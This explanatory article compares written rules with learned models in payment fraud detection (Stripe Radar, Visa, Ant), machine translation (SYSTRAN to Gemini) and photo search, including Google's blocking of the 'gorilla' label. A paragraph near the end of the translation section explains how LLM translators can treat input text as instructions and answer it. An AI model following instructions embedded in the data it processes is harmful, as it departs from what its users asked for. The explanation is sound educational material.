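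Missed attacks are also hard to count. Sands said that Stripe first used the foundation model internally, to suggest which traffic was card testing. Human experts checked the suggestions, and the older model became much better once Stripe trained it on the corrected labels. Part of the benefit therefore came from better labels, which an older kind of model could also use. If the foundation model helped to find most of the attacks included in the total, the 97% figure is too high.

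The Stack, a technology news site, read Stripe's more detailed figures as showing big improvements for Stripe's largest users, but otherwise performance about the same as the older systems or slightly worse.

### One fraud in a thousand

Stripe estimates that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and says that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Suppose a million different customers each make one payment, 1,000 of the payments are fraudulent and 999,000 are legitimate, and Radar catches 90% of the fraud.

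| False-positive rate | Fraudulent payments blocked | Honest customers blocked | Share of blocked payments that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

Even at the lower rate, more than half of the people refused are honest. This would not be visible in overall accuracy, since a system that never blocked anything would classify about 99.9% of payments correctly.

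The same calculation shows why the missing false-positive rate matters. If recall for all fraud rose from 59% to 97%, the system would stop another 380 fraudulent payments in the million. But if its false-positive rate also rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would block another 999 legitimate payments.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the business. ByteByteGo gives the example of a food delivery company that earns $2 an order and loses the profit from nearly 19 orders to each fraud. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the system in the table blocks about 11 honest customers for every fraud it stops, so the company would still save money if it lost only one order from each of them. It might lose more, because in a survey 33% of consumers said they would stop shopping at a business after one false decline. A software firm that charges $200 a month could lose years of payments with each customer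 it turns away.

Firms cannot count their false positives directly, because a blocked payment never goes through and nobody finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Stripe therefore has to estimate its false positive rate statistically.

### What merchants can set themselves

Merchants on some Radar plans can write their own rules, up to 200 for payments, according to Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*. A rule might block all payments over $1,000, or send all prepaid card payments to staff for review. Before switching a rule on, merchants can see how it would have treated the last six months of payments. They can also start by applying it to only 5% of matching payments, or to none while they watch what it would have done.

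Readable rules can still have surprising effects when combined. Stripe's *Rules reference* explains that Radar checks "allow" rules before "block" rules, and that a payment matching an allow rule skips the rest. Its sample set of rules begins by allowing all payments under $10. That rule would let through every 30-cent card test, however high its risk score. A careful reader can work this out in advance, but a merchant trying to speed up small purchases might not think of it. Merchants now have to contact Stripe before they can create allow rules.

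Many rules also use the model's score. Stripe advises a merchant with a lot of foreign fraud to block cards from outside the United States only when the payment also has an elevated risk level. This spares many honest customers, but the merchant can no longer tell from the rule which foreign cards it will block. Those cards can also change when Stripe retrains the model, even if nobody edits the rule. Before each release, Stripe compares the old and new scores and tries to keep the share of payments above each merchant's threshold stable, though the individual payments above it may still change.

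Stripe has made the same change to a common rule about a card's three- or four-digit security code. The old version blocks any payment for which the card issuer reports a wrong code. Since December 2024, new customers have seen a version that makes an exception for payments the model rates as low risk. Sands defended this mix of rules and models by pointing out that honest people mistype their codes.

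Merchants are also leaving more of the thresholds to Stripe. Radar gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99, and by default it has blocked payments with scores of 75 or more. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* says the company is retiring this rule. Merchants instead choose a setting that favours protection, revenue or a balance of the two, and Radar sets the thresholds. Another control temporarily tightens the thresholds when a merchant is under attack, so Radar may block a payment that it would have accepted the day before. Merchants can still set one of the thresholds by hand, and the new settings do not override the rules they have written.

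### The reasons a merchant sees

When Radar blocks a high-risk payment, the merchant gets a reason code, the message "Stripe blocked this charge as too risky" and, on some plans, the score. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the company alters the reported score for a small share of payments to measure how well its models work. A merchant who knows that the customer is honest can add the card or email address to a list of those that Radar will not block in future.

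Stripe's *Risk insights* describes a fuller display, which shows whether the cardholder's name fits the email address, how often payments with that email address succeed, where the buyer and the delivery address are, and which other payments came from the same card or IP address. These details help a merchant judge the payment, but they don't break down the score as Graham's spam filter could. In 2023, Stripe's engineers had a table of the features that most raised or lowered a score, and the company planned to share such information with merchants.

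Embeddings make a score harder to explain because their numbers don't correspond to named features. Sands told The Cognitive Revolution that the foundation model can produce short explanations, such as "gibberish email", and that an LLM then judges whether each one fits the payment and others like it. Stripe does not trace the explanation back through the network, so an email address can be gibberish without being the reason for the high score. Such an explanation may be enough for a merchant deciding whether to ship an order, but laws on automated decisions can require more.

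### Other payment firms and banks

Visa's researchers published two payment foundation models in November 2025. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained to predict a card's next payment, including the merchant and amount, from the card's earlier payments. It also predicts how the payment network will respond to the current payment, for example by approving or declining it. Visa has more than 150 million merchants, too many to score every time, so training compares the right merchant with a random sample of wrong ones. Very rare and new merchants share identifiers, so the model cannot always tell them apart.

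TREASURE improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over Visa's existing systems. Visa Research's other model, *TransactionGPT* (2025), can generate plausible future payments, and it also beat an existing system at spotting anomalies.

Banks have broader data. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business payments, describes PRAGMA, a family of models trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. Firms can adapt PRAGMA to tasks such as credit scoring and fraud detection. A bigger model did not always help. PRAGMA modestly improved predictions of whether a subscription payment would recur the next month, and the improvement stayed nearly flat as the model grew a hundredfold.

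JPMorgan has built a single model to detect fraud, predict whether a payment will be authorised and decide when to retry one that failed. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026) reports that it improved card fraud detection by up to 85.5% over the bank's task-specific models. The figure in the title is the best result for card payments. For fraud in ACH payments, which are transfers between American bank accounts, the gain was 27.4%.

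The most informative test comes from Ant International, a payment company based in Singapore. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 7 billion weights that combines payment histories, hand-engineered features and a map of the links between users. From June to October 2026 the company randomly assigned live payments to this model or to one of two older systems. For the first eight weeks all three only scored the payments, without intervening. This avoided the problem of unknown outcomes, because the researchers could later see which payments turned out to be fraudulent.

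They then checked how much of the fraud was among the 0.5% of payments that each system scored as riskiest. Because every system flags the same number of payments, none can improve its recall just by flagging more. The paper does not give the number of honest payments flagged, but it can be estimated by applying Stripe's fraud rate of one in 1,000 to a million payments, of which each system would flag 5,000:

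| System | Recall in the test | Fraudulent payments flagged, of 1,000 | Honest payments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 7.39% | 74 | 4,926 |
| Earlier neural network | 16.52% | 165 | 4,835 |
| Foundation model | 29.79% | 298 | 4,702 |

The foundation model finds four times as much fraud as the decision trees and flags slightly fewer legitimate payments. But at this fraud rate, about 94% of the payments it flags are still legitimate, and it misses 70% of the fraud.

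In the second stage, each system's scores decided which payments the company acted on. The foundation model's rate of *chargebacks*, payments that banks reverse after a dispute, was 28% lower than the trees', or 26% lower after adjusting for dates. This fits the first stage, in which the foundation model had four times the trees' recall and missed 70.2% of fraud, while the trees missed 92.6%. That leaves 24% fewer fraudulent payments, so losses should fall by about a quarter.

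Tests on artificial data can overstate how much fraud a model will catch in real payments. Ant's model caught 30% of the fraud in Ant's real payments, but the same type of model caught 83% in a public set of artificial card payments when the riskiest 0.5% were flagged. On the same test, PRAGMA caught 72% and TransactionGPT 48%. With only 0.1% of payments flagged, PRAGMA did slightly better than Ant's model.

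The model also worked for new businesses. For two groups of merchants, a pretrained version given a quarter of the labelled examples beat one trained from scratch on all of them. The best data for pretraining was harder to predict. For one group, with 10% of the labels, pretraining on the other group's payments worked better than pretraining on its own. With 25%, the order reversed, and the version pretrained on the other group's payments caught less fraud than it had with 10%. Some of this may be due to chance.

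Ant's model makes only part of the decision. A separate system combines the model's score with written rules and the limit on how many payments the company may stop, all within a quarter of a second.

Payments made by AI agents could cause a large distribution shift. The Stack notes that most of Stripe's training data dates from before software agents could spend money on their own. An agent might buy very quickly and at odd hours, as a card tester does, but with its owner's permission. Radar now scores payments made through Stripe's own checkout page on how likely they are to come from a malicious bot. As Bakouch suggests, merchants can use the score to block automated purchases of limited-edition items.

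## Translation: from grammar rules to a general language model

A spam filter or fraud check can make only two kinds of error, flagging something harmless or missing something harmful, but a translation program writes text, which can be wrong in many more ways. Google Translate relied mainly on rule-based software from SYSTRAN until October 2007. Google then switched to statistics about phrases, adopted neural networks in 2016, and began moving to Gemini, its family of general-purpose language models, in December 2025.

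Ambiguous words have long been a standard test of translation programs. Bar-Hillel (1960) used the sentence "The box was in the pen". In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, readers take "pen" to mean a playpen because they know a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that no dictionary or program gave a computer this knowledge. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, use another example: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." In French the first sentence could be "Il a vu son canard" (he saw her bird) or "Il l'a vue se baisser" (he saw her lower her head). The second sentence shows that the woman is ducking, so the example also tests how much of the surrounding text a system can use.

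### SYSTRAN's rules

A rule-based engine works from dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists have written. Given "He saw her duck", it identifies "he" as the subject and "saw" as the past tense of "see". But "her" can be a possessive before a noun or an object before a verb, so the engine needs another rule to choose between them. If that rule selects the noun, the result is "Il a vu son canard". Anyone who has read the rule can predict that the engine will also translate "He saw her swallow" as a sentence about a bird.

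The mention of a football does not help, because the rules process one sentence at a time. A linguist could add a rule that treats "duck" as a verb whenever "football" occurs nearby, but that rule would mistranslate "He saw her duck chase the football." Languages have many such cases. Och (2006), in *Statistical machine translation live*, wrote that most commercial systems still used rules, which took linguists a lot of work. Och's team at Google was building a replacement.

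### Counting phrases

The new method did not use linguists. *Google Seeks World of Instant Translations* (Tanner, 2007) reported that Google fed its computers documents that people had already translated and let the computers find the patterns.

A *phrase-based system* cuts a sentence into short runs of words and looks up how often human translators rendered each run in a particular way. It multiplies these frequencies by a score for how natural the result sounds, which it learns from ordinary French text. With made-up numbers, the calculation for "He saw her duck" might look like this:

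| Candidate | Phrase frequencies | Fluency score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Il a vu + son canard | 0.8 × 0.9 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Il l'a vue + se baisser | 0.6 × 0.1 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Il l'a vue + canard | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The bird has the higher product because "duck" usually means the bird in the translated documents. Centrone and colleagues imagine a system that also takes nearby words into account, giving the verb a probability of 0.9 and the bird 0.1 when "football" is close by. The first product then drops to 0.4 and the second rises to 5.4. But a standard phrase-based system translates each sentence separately and looks at only a few words at once, so it wouldn't take into account the word "football" in the next sentence.

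The gain in generality was still large. Och told the Los Angeles Times (2010) that Google had reached 52 languages in two and a half years, and that he was surprised it could handle languages as small as Haitian Creole. Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) put the number at 58, including Latin. But Och said Google could not build a system for a language without human translations to learn from.

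An engineer could look up the entry for "her duck" and see why the system had translated "duck" as the bird. But nobody could read the whole table, because the best systems held hundreds of gigabytes of data in memory.

### The neural system of 2016

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that uses the whole source sentence for every word it writes, without a phrase table. An eight-layer *encoder* reads the source sentence and turns each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. A *decoder*, also with eight layers, then writes the translation from left to right, taking into account what it has written so far. To avoid unknown words, the system splits text into pieces from a fixed set of about 32,000. For example, it splits "feud" into "fe" and "ud".

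*Attention* connects the two parts by calculating how much each source word should count at each step. Suppose the system is translating "He saw her duck to avoid the football", and the decoder has written "Il" and must continue with either "a vu" or "l'a vue". A small network gives every source word a score *s*. Say "duck" gets 3, "avoid" gets 2 and the other six words get 0. The system computes e^s for each word and divides it by the total, which is 20.1 + 7.4 + 6 = 33.5. This gives "duck" a weight of 0.60, "avoid" 0.22 and each of the others 0.03. The decoder receives the average of the encoder's lists, weighted by these values. Because "avoid" contributes a good deal to that average, "l'a vue" becomes more likely.

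The system learned both the scores and how the decoder uses the average from translated sentences, without a hand-written rule linking ducking with avoiding things. But it was trained on single sentences, so it would not take the football in Centrone and colleagues' original version into account either.

Google's engineers kept a few hand-written formulas. Neural systems sometimes left out part of a sentence, so one formula penalised a candidate translation if the model had given too little attention to some of the source words. Another stopped the system from favouring short translations. In an English–French test, the two formulas together raised the BLEU score from 30.3 to 31.4. BLEU automatically scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

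### What "60% fewer errors" means

Wu and colleagues compared the new system with Google's phrase-based one in six translation directions. For each direction, they took 500 random sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. People fluent in both languages saw the phrase-based, neural and human translations side by side and rated each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of the gap to human that closed |
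|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

The percentages in the last column are the neural system's gain divided by the gap between the phrase-based and human scores. Google summarised the result as a reduction in translation errors of about 60%, although nobody counted errors. The shortfall from a perfect 6 shrank by 25% to 49%. Scores improved in all six directions, but the sentences were fairly simple and stood alone, and the raters did not always understand them fully.

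Automatic scores were an even worse guide to translation quality. Extra training to improve the BLEU score raised it from 40.35 to 41.16 for English–French, but the human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. The team left that training out of its experiments on production data.

### Language pairs the model had never seen

Earlier systems needed separate rules or a separate phrase table for each translation direction, and the first neural systems needed a separate model for each. With 100 languages there are 9,900 directions, and even a service that routes everything through English needs about 200 models.

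In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) replaced separate models for each language pair with one model for many languages. They left the network unchanged and added a marker at the start of each input to name the target language. The model inferred the source language from the text. One version was trained only on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish examples, yet it could translate Portuguese directly into Spanish, an ability called *zero-shot translation*. This was the clearest early gain in generality, because SYSTRAN's rules or a phrase table would have needed additional material for the new pair.

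Zero-shot translation was usable but worse than translating through English with two separate neural models. From Portuguese to Spanish, it scored 21.6 BLEU, against 30.9 for translating through English. Training on the reverse directions as well, which the researchers had not expected to help, raised the score to 24.8. Adding a small amount of Portuguese–Spanish data raised it to 31.8, slightly above the 31.5 of a model built for that pair alone. Between Spanish and Japanese, which have little in common, zero-shot translation scored 9.1, about half the score for translating through English.

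This seems to have worked partly because the model represented meaning similarly across languages. When the researchers mapped its internal numbers for sentences in English, Japanese and Korean, translations of the same sentence lay close together. But in the Portuguese–Spanish model, many zero-shot translations lay in a separate region, and these tended to be worse.

Sharing one model also meant that languages could affect each other, whereas editing a German phrase table could not affect Japanese. A model for 12 translation directions, no bigger than an ordinary model for one, had BLEU scores 5.6% lower on average than single-direction models. The English-to-German score fell from 26.4 to 23.2, while the English-to-Spanish score hardly changed.

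### Clumsy errors and fluent ones

Wu and colleagues printed several French translations from their neural system next to ones from Edinburgh's phrase-based system. The phrase-based translations are often ungrammatical. In one, an American official's reply begins "Les Etats-Unis n'est pas effectuer", roughly "The United States is not to carry out", but a patient reader can still work out what it means. Raters gave that translation a score of 3 and the neural version a 6.

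The neural system's mistakes are harder to notice. In another sentence, recent events "have unnerved foreign investors and locals", but the neural system translated "unnerved" with a French verb meaning "attracted". The French is smooth and plausible, so a reader without the English has no reason to doubt it. The phrase-based system got the verb right. In a third sentence, about a "dog walker trapped in the quarry", the neural system translated "dog walker" as "dog sled".

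Small changes in wording can cause or remove such errors. Davis (2023), in *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, gave Google Translate the sentence "The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working." The system correctly chose the French for a person who stops working. When Davis changed "mechanic" to "mechanics", it got the sentence wrong. Davis was collecting failures, so the example does not indicate how often this happens.

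In the worst case, the translation has nothing to do with the source, which researchers call a *hallucination*. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, distinguish fluent text that has little or nothing to do with the original from output that keeps repeating a word or phrase. They studied M2M-100, a family of translation-only models for 100 languages, in more than 100 translation directions. For some directions involving languages with little training data, the hallucination rate was well above 10%.

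The researchers also made small changes to sentences that the models had translated acceptably, such as adding a misspelling, a wrong capital letter or an extra common word at the start. The largest M2M-100 model then hallucinated on about 0.3% of sentences translated into languages with little data, and on none translated into the five languages with the most. ChatGPT's rates were 0.06% for the low-data languages and 0.18% for those in between. These rates are low, but the quality of the original translation barely helped predict which sentences would fail. For Asturian, a language of northern Spain, the largest M2M-100 model did worse than the smallest.

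*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) gives another reason why hallucinations are hard to foresee. In its test data, 2,178 English sentences led to hallucinations when translated into Chinese, but only 5 to 19 of these did so in each other language tested. A list of sentences to avoid would therefore have to differ for each target language.

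A written rule can catch repetitive hallucinations. It counts how often the most frequent word sequence appears in the translation and in the source, and flags the translation if its count is higher by more than a set amount. The rule doesn't detect invented text that reads fluently. Guerreiro and colleagues had more success passing the sentence to a second translation system. This helped little when the second model shared the first one's design and training data, but a quite different model often did better.

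### Gemini takes over

*Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) announced the latest design on 12 December 2025. The rollout began in the United States and India, for text between English and nearly 20 other languages. Google gave the example of an idiom in the sentence "He announced it right before me and really stole my thunder", which was translated into Spanish as stealing all the limelight, whereas a literal translation would have referred to thunder.

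An LLM can also process both sentences of the duck example at once. The fear of the football is then part of the input when the model translates "duck", which should lead it to "Il l'a vue se baisser". But a wider context and more training do not guarantee the expected reading. When Farrell tried Bar-Hillel's sentence in Italian, Google Translate and its competitor DeepL both chose an enclosure, while the LLM GPT-4 chose the writing pen.

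On average, LLMs have nevertheless overtaken the older systems. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) cites a study in which leading LLMs beat DeepL and the Google Translate of the time on every language pair. WMT, an annual translation contest, provides stronger evidence because people judge the results. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. In 10 of these it matched or beat professional human translators. The organisers chose difficult texts for much of the test using a model that estimates translation difficulty from the source text alone, so difficulty can be predicted to some extent.

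The results varied by language. For Egyptian Arabic, Gemini scored 60.6 out of 100, behind GPT-4.1 at 77.0 and the human translation at 78.5. For Maasai, spoken in Kenya, Gemini came first with only 9.8, but the human translation got 9.6 and the judges barely agreed with each other, so these scores are weak evidence about the quality of either translation. In a repeat of Google's experience with BLEU, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic rankings for all except one language pair but did considerably worse with human judges, possibly because it had been trained to score well on similar automatic measures.

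Translation failures are sometimes concentrated in one kind of text. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested general-purpose LLMs on the Greek of the ancient physician Galen. The models averaged 95.2 for quality on a work that already had a modern translation, with 5 critical errors in 30 translations. They averaged 79.9 on a work that had none, with 57 critical errors. Much of the difference came from two passages dense with pharmacology, on which every model failed. The other passages in that work scored within 2 to 4 points of the first work. A scholar who knows this can have an expert check the pharmacological passages.

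Languages with little text online remain a more serious problem. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that LLMs often hallucinated when translating Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. In many cases they produced invented output for an entire set of medical conversations, and some of it was racist or violent. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) reports human checks of 200 sentences in each direction for Sylheti, a language close to Bangla. With ordinary prompts, five LLMs typically produced hallucinated or inconsistent content in 15% to 17% of translations. Adding written guidance about the dialect to the prompt reduced this to about 13%.

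### When the model stops translating

An LLM may also add text that nobody asked for. *TransClean* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) had 12 openly available LLMs translate 66,000 sentences and counted how often the output contained an explanation or was in the wrong language. It tested three prompts: the first gave only the names of the two languages, the second asked for a translation, and the third asked for a translation and nothing else.

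| Model | Language names only | Request to translate | Request for the translation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.3% | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.6% | 69.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.6% | 28.1% | 9.1% |
| T5Gemma XL | 46.3% | 27.6% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

A clearer request halved the problem for Qwen2.5 but made it much worse for Llama, and nobody could have predicted this from reading the prompts. The strictest prompt helped nearly every model but never brought the rate to zero. Some of the remaining cases may be false positives, because Qian and Scherrer detected explanations with a written rule that searches for words such as "explanation". Under the strictest prompt, ten of the twelve models had almost the same rate of flagged explanations, around 3%, which would be a strange coincidence if all of them were real explanations.

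In February 2026, users found that Google Translate's Gemini mode sometimes answered a text instead of translating it, while the classic mode did not, according to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026). Google had not commented publicly when the report appeared on 9 February.

The difference comes from how the two kinds of model are trained. A translation-only network is trained only on texts paired with their translations, so a question in English always comes with the same question in another language, such as Spanish, and never with an answer. The only instruction Johnson and colleagues' model could take was the marker for the target language, which the software added. A translation-only network can mistranslate a question or hallucinate, but it has never learned to answer one.

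An LLM has learned to translate, but also to answer questions, write code and do many other things. It translates when instructed to, and it receives both the instruction and the text to translate as words in the same input. Developers can mark where the text begins and train the model to translate everything after that point rather than follow it as instructions. The model's behavior in a given case still depends on its weights, so developers can't guarantee that it will do this. The same weakness makes commands unreliable in LLM assistants.

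LLMs are also useful for translation partly because they can take instructions. A user can ask for a formal tone, or for a product name to stay in English. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that the 2026 contest would include instructions on how to translate each text. A model that ignored every instruction in its input would fail that part of the test.

Google could check the output before showing it, for example with a program that identifies its language. That would catch a reply in the wrong language, but not a fluent answer in the right one.

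## Image search: from captions to pictures, and a label that was switched off

Early image search made little use of the images themselves. Google Images turned 25 in July 2026, according to Moon (2026), in *Google Images is getting a makeover for its 25th anniversary*. Rosenberg (2013), in *Improving Photo Search*, explained that for years it could rank pictures by the words on the web page and the image's file name. A search for "hibiscus" would easily find a file called red-hibiscus.jpg on a gardening page headed "Growing hibiscus". But if a florist's page showed a delivery van beside the words "fresh flowers", a search for flowers might return the van. An engineer could trace that mistake to the words on the page.

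This method fails on private photos. A camera names its files something like IMG_4032.jpg, and no web page text surrounds them. The file usually records when the camera took the picture and sometimes where, so a search by date can work, but a search for "hibiscus" has nothing to match. Owners could type in labels, though few people would do so for thousands of photos.

### Labels from pixels

In the ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photos into 1,000 categories. In October 2012 a team from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won it easily with a deep-learning model called a *convolutional network*. Such a network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position, so it can detect a petal anywhere in the picture. The design dated from the 1990s, but faster computers and new training techniques had made much larger versions practical.

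Google trained similar models, and on its test photos they had double the *average precision* of the other methods it had tried. Average precision is higher when a search ranks the right pictures near the top. If a library has two flower photos and a search for flowers ranks them first and third, flower photos make up 1/1 of the results down to the first and 2/3 of the results down to the third, which averages 0.83. If the search ranks them fourth and eighth, the shares are 1/4 and 2/8, which averages 0.25.

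Google acquired the rights to the Toronto technology and launched its own version in a little over six months. Google (2013) announced in May that people could search their photos on Google+, its social network, by what the pictures showed. The Next Web (2013) reported that typing "my photos of flowers" brought up flower pictures without relying on tags or captions.

The network turned each photo into an embedding, and its last layer scored every label with a weighted sum, much as the shop's complaint model did with words. People still chose the labels. Rosenberg's team started with about 2,000 categories that were popular on Google+ and kept the 1,100 that the model identified most precisely. Each label was a database entry rather than a word, so "jaguar" the animal and "Jaguar" the car had separate labels.

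The training pictures came from the web, where a flower photo is often a careful close-up. Personal photos are more cluttered, but the model worked well despite this distribution shift. It also recognised a "meal" or a "kiss", which are hard to define by colour, texture or shape. Rosenberg described several of these successes as surprising. The model could handle far more than hand-written rules for pixels could have, but even its developers had to test it to find out what it could do.

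Its mistakes seemed encouraging too. It mistook a donkey for a dog and a banana slug for a snake, whereas other systems might mistake a tree for a dog. Rosenberg called its errors "reasonable" because a person might make them, which also makes them easier to anticipate. But average precision doesn't measure the harm a wrong label does, so labelling a donkey as a dog lowers the score as much as a label that degrades a person.

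### Searches that nobody listed in advance

A fixed list limits what people can search for. If the list has "dress" but not "purple dress", engineers must collect and label more pictures before the model can learn it. Researchers removed this limit by putting pictures and words into one shared set of embeddings.

An early system was DeViSE, which Frome and colleagues built in 2013. As *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains, it started with word embeddings learned from Wikipedia and a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Further training adjusted the picture embeddings so that each scored higher with the right label than with randomly chosen ones. The score is a *dot product*, which multiplies two lists of numbers position by position and adds the results. Because related words have similar embeddings, a photo of an animal missing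 from the training photos could still get an embedding close to that of the right name.

*Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings* (2013) describes a simpler method that uses the same two parts. It averages the embeddings of the image network's most probable labels, weighted by their probabilities. If the network gives a photo a probability of 0.6 for "horse" and 0.4 for "tiger", the average might lie close to "zebra". The researchers tested both methods on labels outside the 1,000 used in training. DeViSE was more general than an ordinary classifier but did worse on the original 1,000 categories.

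In 2021 the AI company OpenAI also removed the fixed list from training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* introduced its model CLIP, which learned from pictures and the text that accompanied them on the internet. The captions that early image search had matched word for word became training data. The training program takes a batch of pictures and their texts and adjusts the embeddings so that each picture has a high dot product with its own text and a low one with the others.

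For illustration, suppose an embedding has just two numbers, one for dogs and one for beaches, and that the search "dog on a beach" has the embedding (0.7, 0.7):

| Photo | Embedding | Dot product with the search |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| Dog in a garden | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.70 + 0 = 0.70 |
| Empty beach | (0.0, 1.0) | 0 + 0.70 = 0.70 |

The right photo comes first even though nobody created a label for dogs on beaches. But such a system is harder to check before release. An employee could read through 1,100 labels and ask which might cause offence if the model applied them wrongly, but couldn't read through every phrase a user might type.

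### The gorilla label

Google released Photos as a separate app in May 2015. In late June, Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer in Brooklyn, posted a screenshot on Twitter showing that the app had grouped pictures of him and a Black friend under the heading "Gorillas". The label repeated a centuries-old racist comparison.

About two hours later, Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social products, asked Alciné for permission to examine his account data to find the cause, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Alciné said that the app mislabeled only his pictures with that friend. Google's first fix did not work, so the company stopped giving any photo the "gorilla" tag, according to a 2015 report in the AI Incident Database. Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’*, which reproduces a news report from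 that week, describes the removal as temporary.

Google apologised. Zunger said the company was also working on longer-term fixes, including "words to be careful about in photos of people" and better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. The app had already tagged dogs as horses in May.

Two former Google employees later told The New York Times that the failure occurred because the training collection had too few photos of Black people and Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature before launch (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023). A wider trial might have revealed the error, but only if someone had happened to upload a photo that triggered it.

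The temporary removal was still in place when WIRED reporters searched a collection of 40,000 images, with many animals in it, for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" since the incident and now also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Five years later, The New York Times searched a collection of 44 images.

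| Search in Google Photos | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon | Found | Nothing |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing |
| Lemur | Not reported | Found |

The 2023 collection was small, but it contained all of these primates, and the app found most other animals in it. Google seems to have widened the block between the two tests. A spokesman told the newspaper that Google had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

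Apple's photo app did much the same, although it was not involved in the 2015 incident. In the 2023 test, a search for "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the written word, such as one of Gorilla Tape. Apple would not comment, but an earlier complaint suggests that its app also blocked particular words. In *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), an iPhone user reported that searching for "monkey" returned nothing, while searching for "animals" returned the user's monkey photos. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals of any kind, and Amazon's app returned various primates for "gorilla".

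It is unclear whether Google's block is still in place in 2026. AI Incident Database's *Incident 587*, the entry on the missing primates, still relies only on the 2023 newspaper test. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* says the block remained nearly a decade later, but cites no new test. Shah's *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (June 2026) reported complaints that the newest search struggled to find photos of a monkey at the zoo. The cause could be the old block or just poor search.

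### Why Google blocked a word

Google put a written rule on top of a learned model. The rule prevents the app from showing one of the model's possible outputs, without correcting the model's weights. Anyone who knows the rule can predict that no person will appear under "Gorillas" again.

Retraining could not offer the same certainty. Suppose Google had added many more photos of Black people to the training data, then tested the new model on a million photos of people without a single wrong "gorilla" label. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n photos is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. So at the usual 95% confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as three in a million.

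That would be an excellent result for most products. But users were uploading more than six billion photos a day by 2024, according to Google's *Ask Photos*. If a third of these showed people, three errors in a million would mean 6,000 insulting labels a day. To show that the rate was below one a day, Google would need to test about six billion photos of people, similar to those users upload, without a single error. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that "it only takes one mistake to have massive social ramifications".

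Later research on CLIP and similar models supports this caution. OpenAI gave CLIP 10,000 photos of faces and a list of categories that included "gorilla" and "criminal". VentureBeat's *Audit finds gender and age bias in OpenAI's CLIP model* reports that CLIP put 4.9% of all the photos, and about 14% of the photos of Black people, in non-human categories. CLIP also put 16.5% of men in categories related to crime. *DataComp* (2023) repeated the test on newer models, which put at most 0.1% of any group in non-human categories but still labelled a significant proportion of people as criminals.

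Better data had apparently fixed most of one problem but not another. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024) found that, with more training data, the 14 models it tested became less likely to label people as apes but more likely to label them as criminals. Engineers who checked only for the ape label would have concluded that the extra data had helped. These tests forced the models to choose from a list that included offensive labels, so the rates do not indicate how often a photo app would make such mistakes. Even so, an error rate of 0.1% is far too high for a service with billions of photos.

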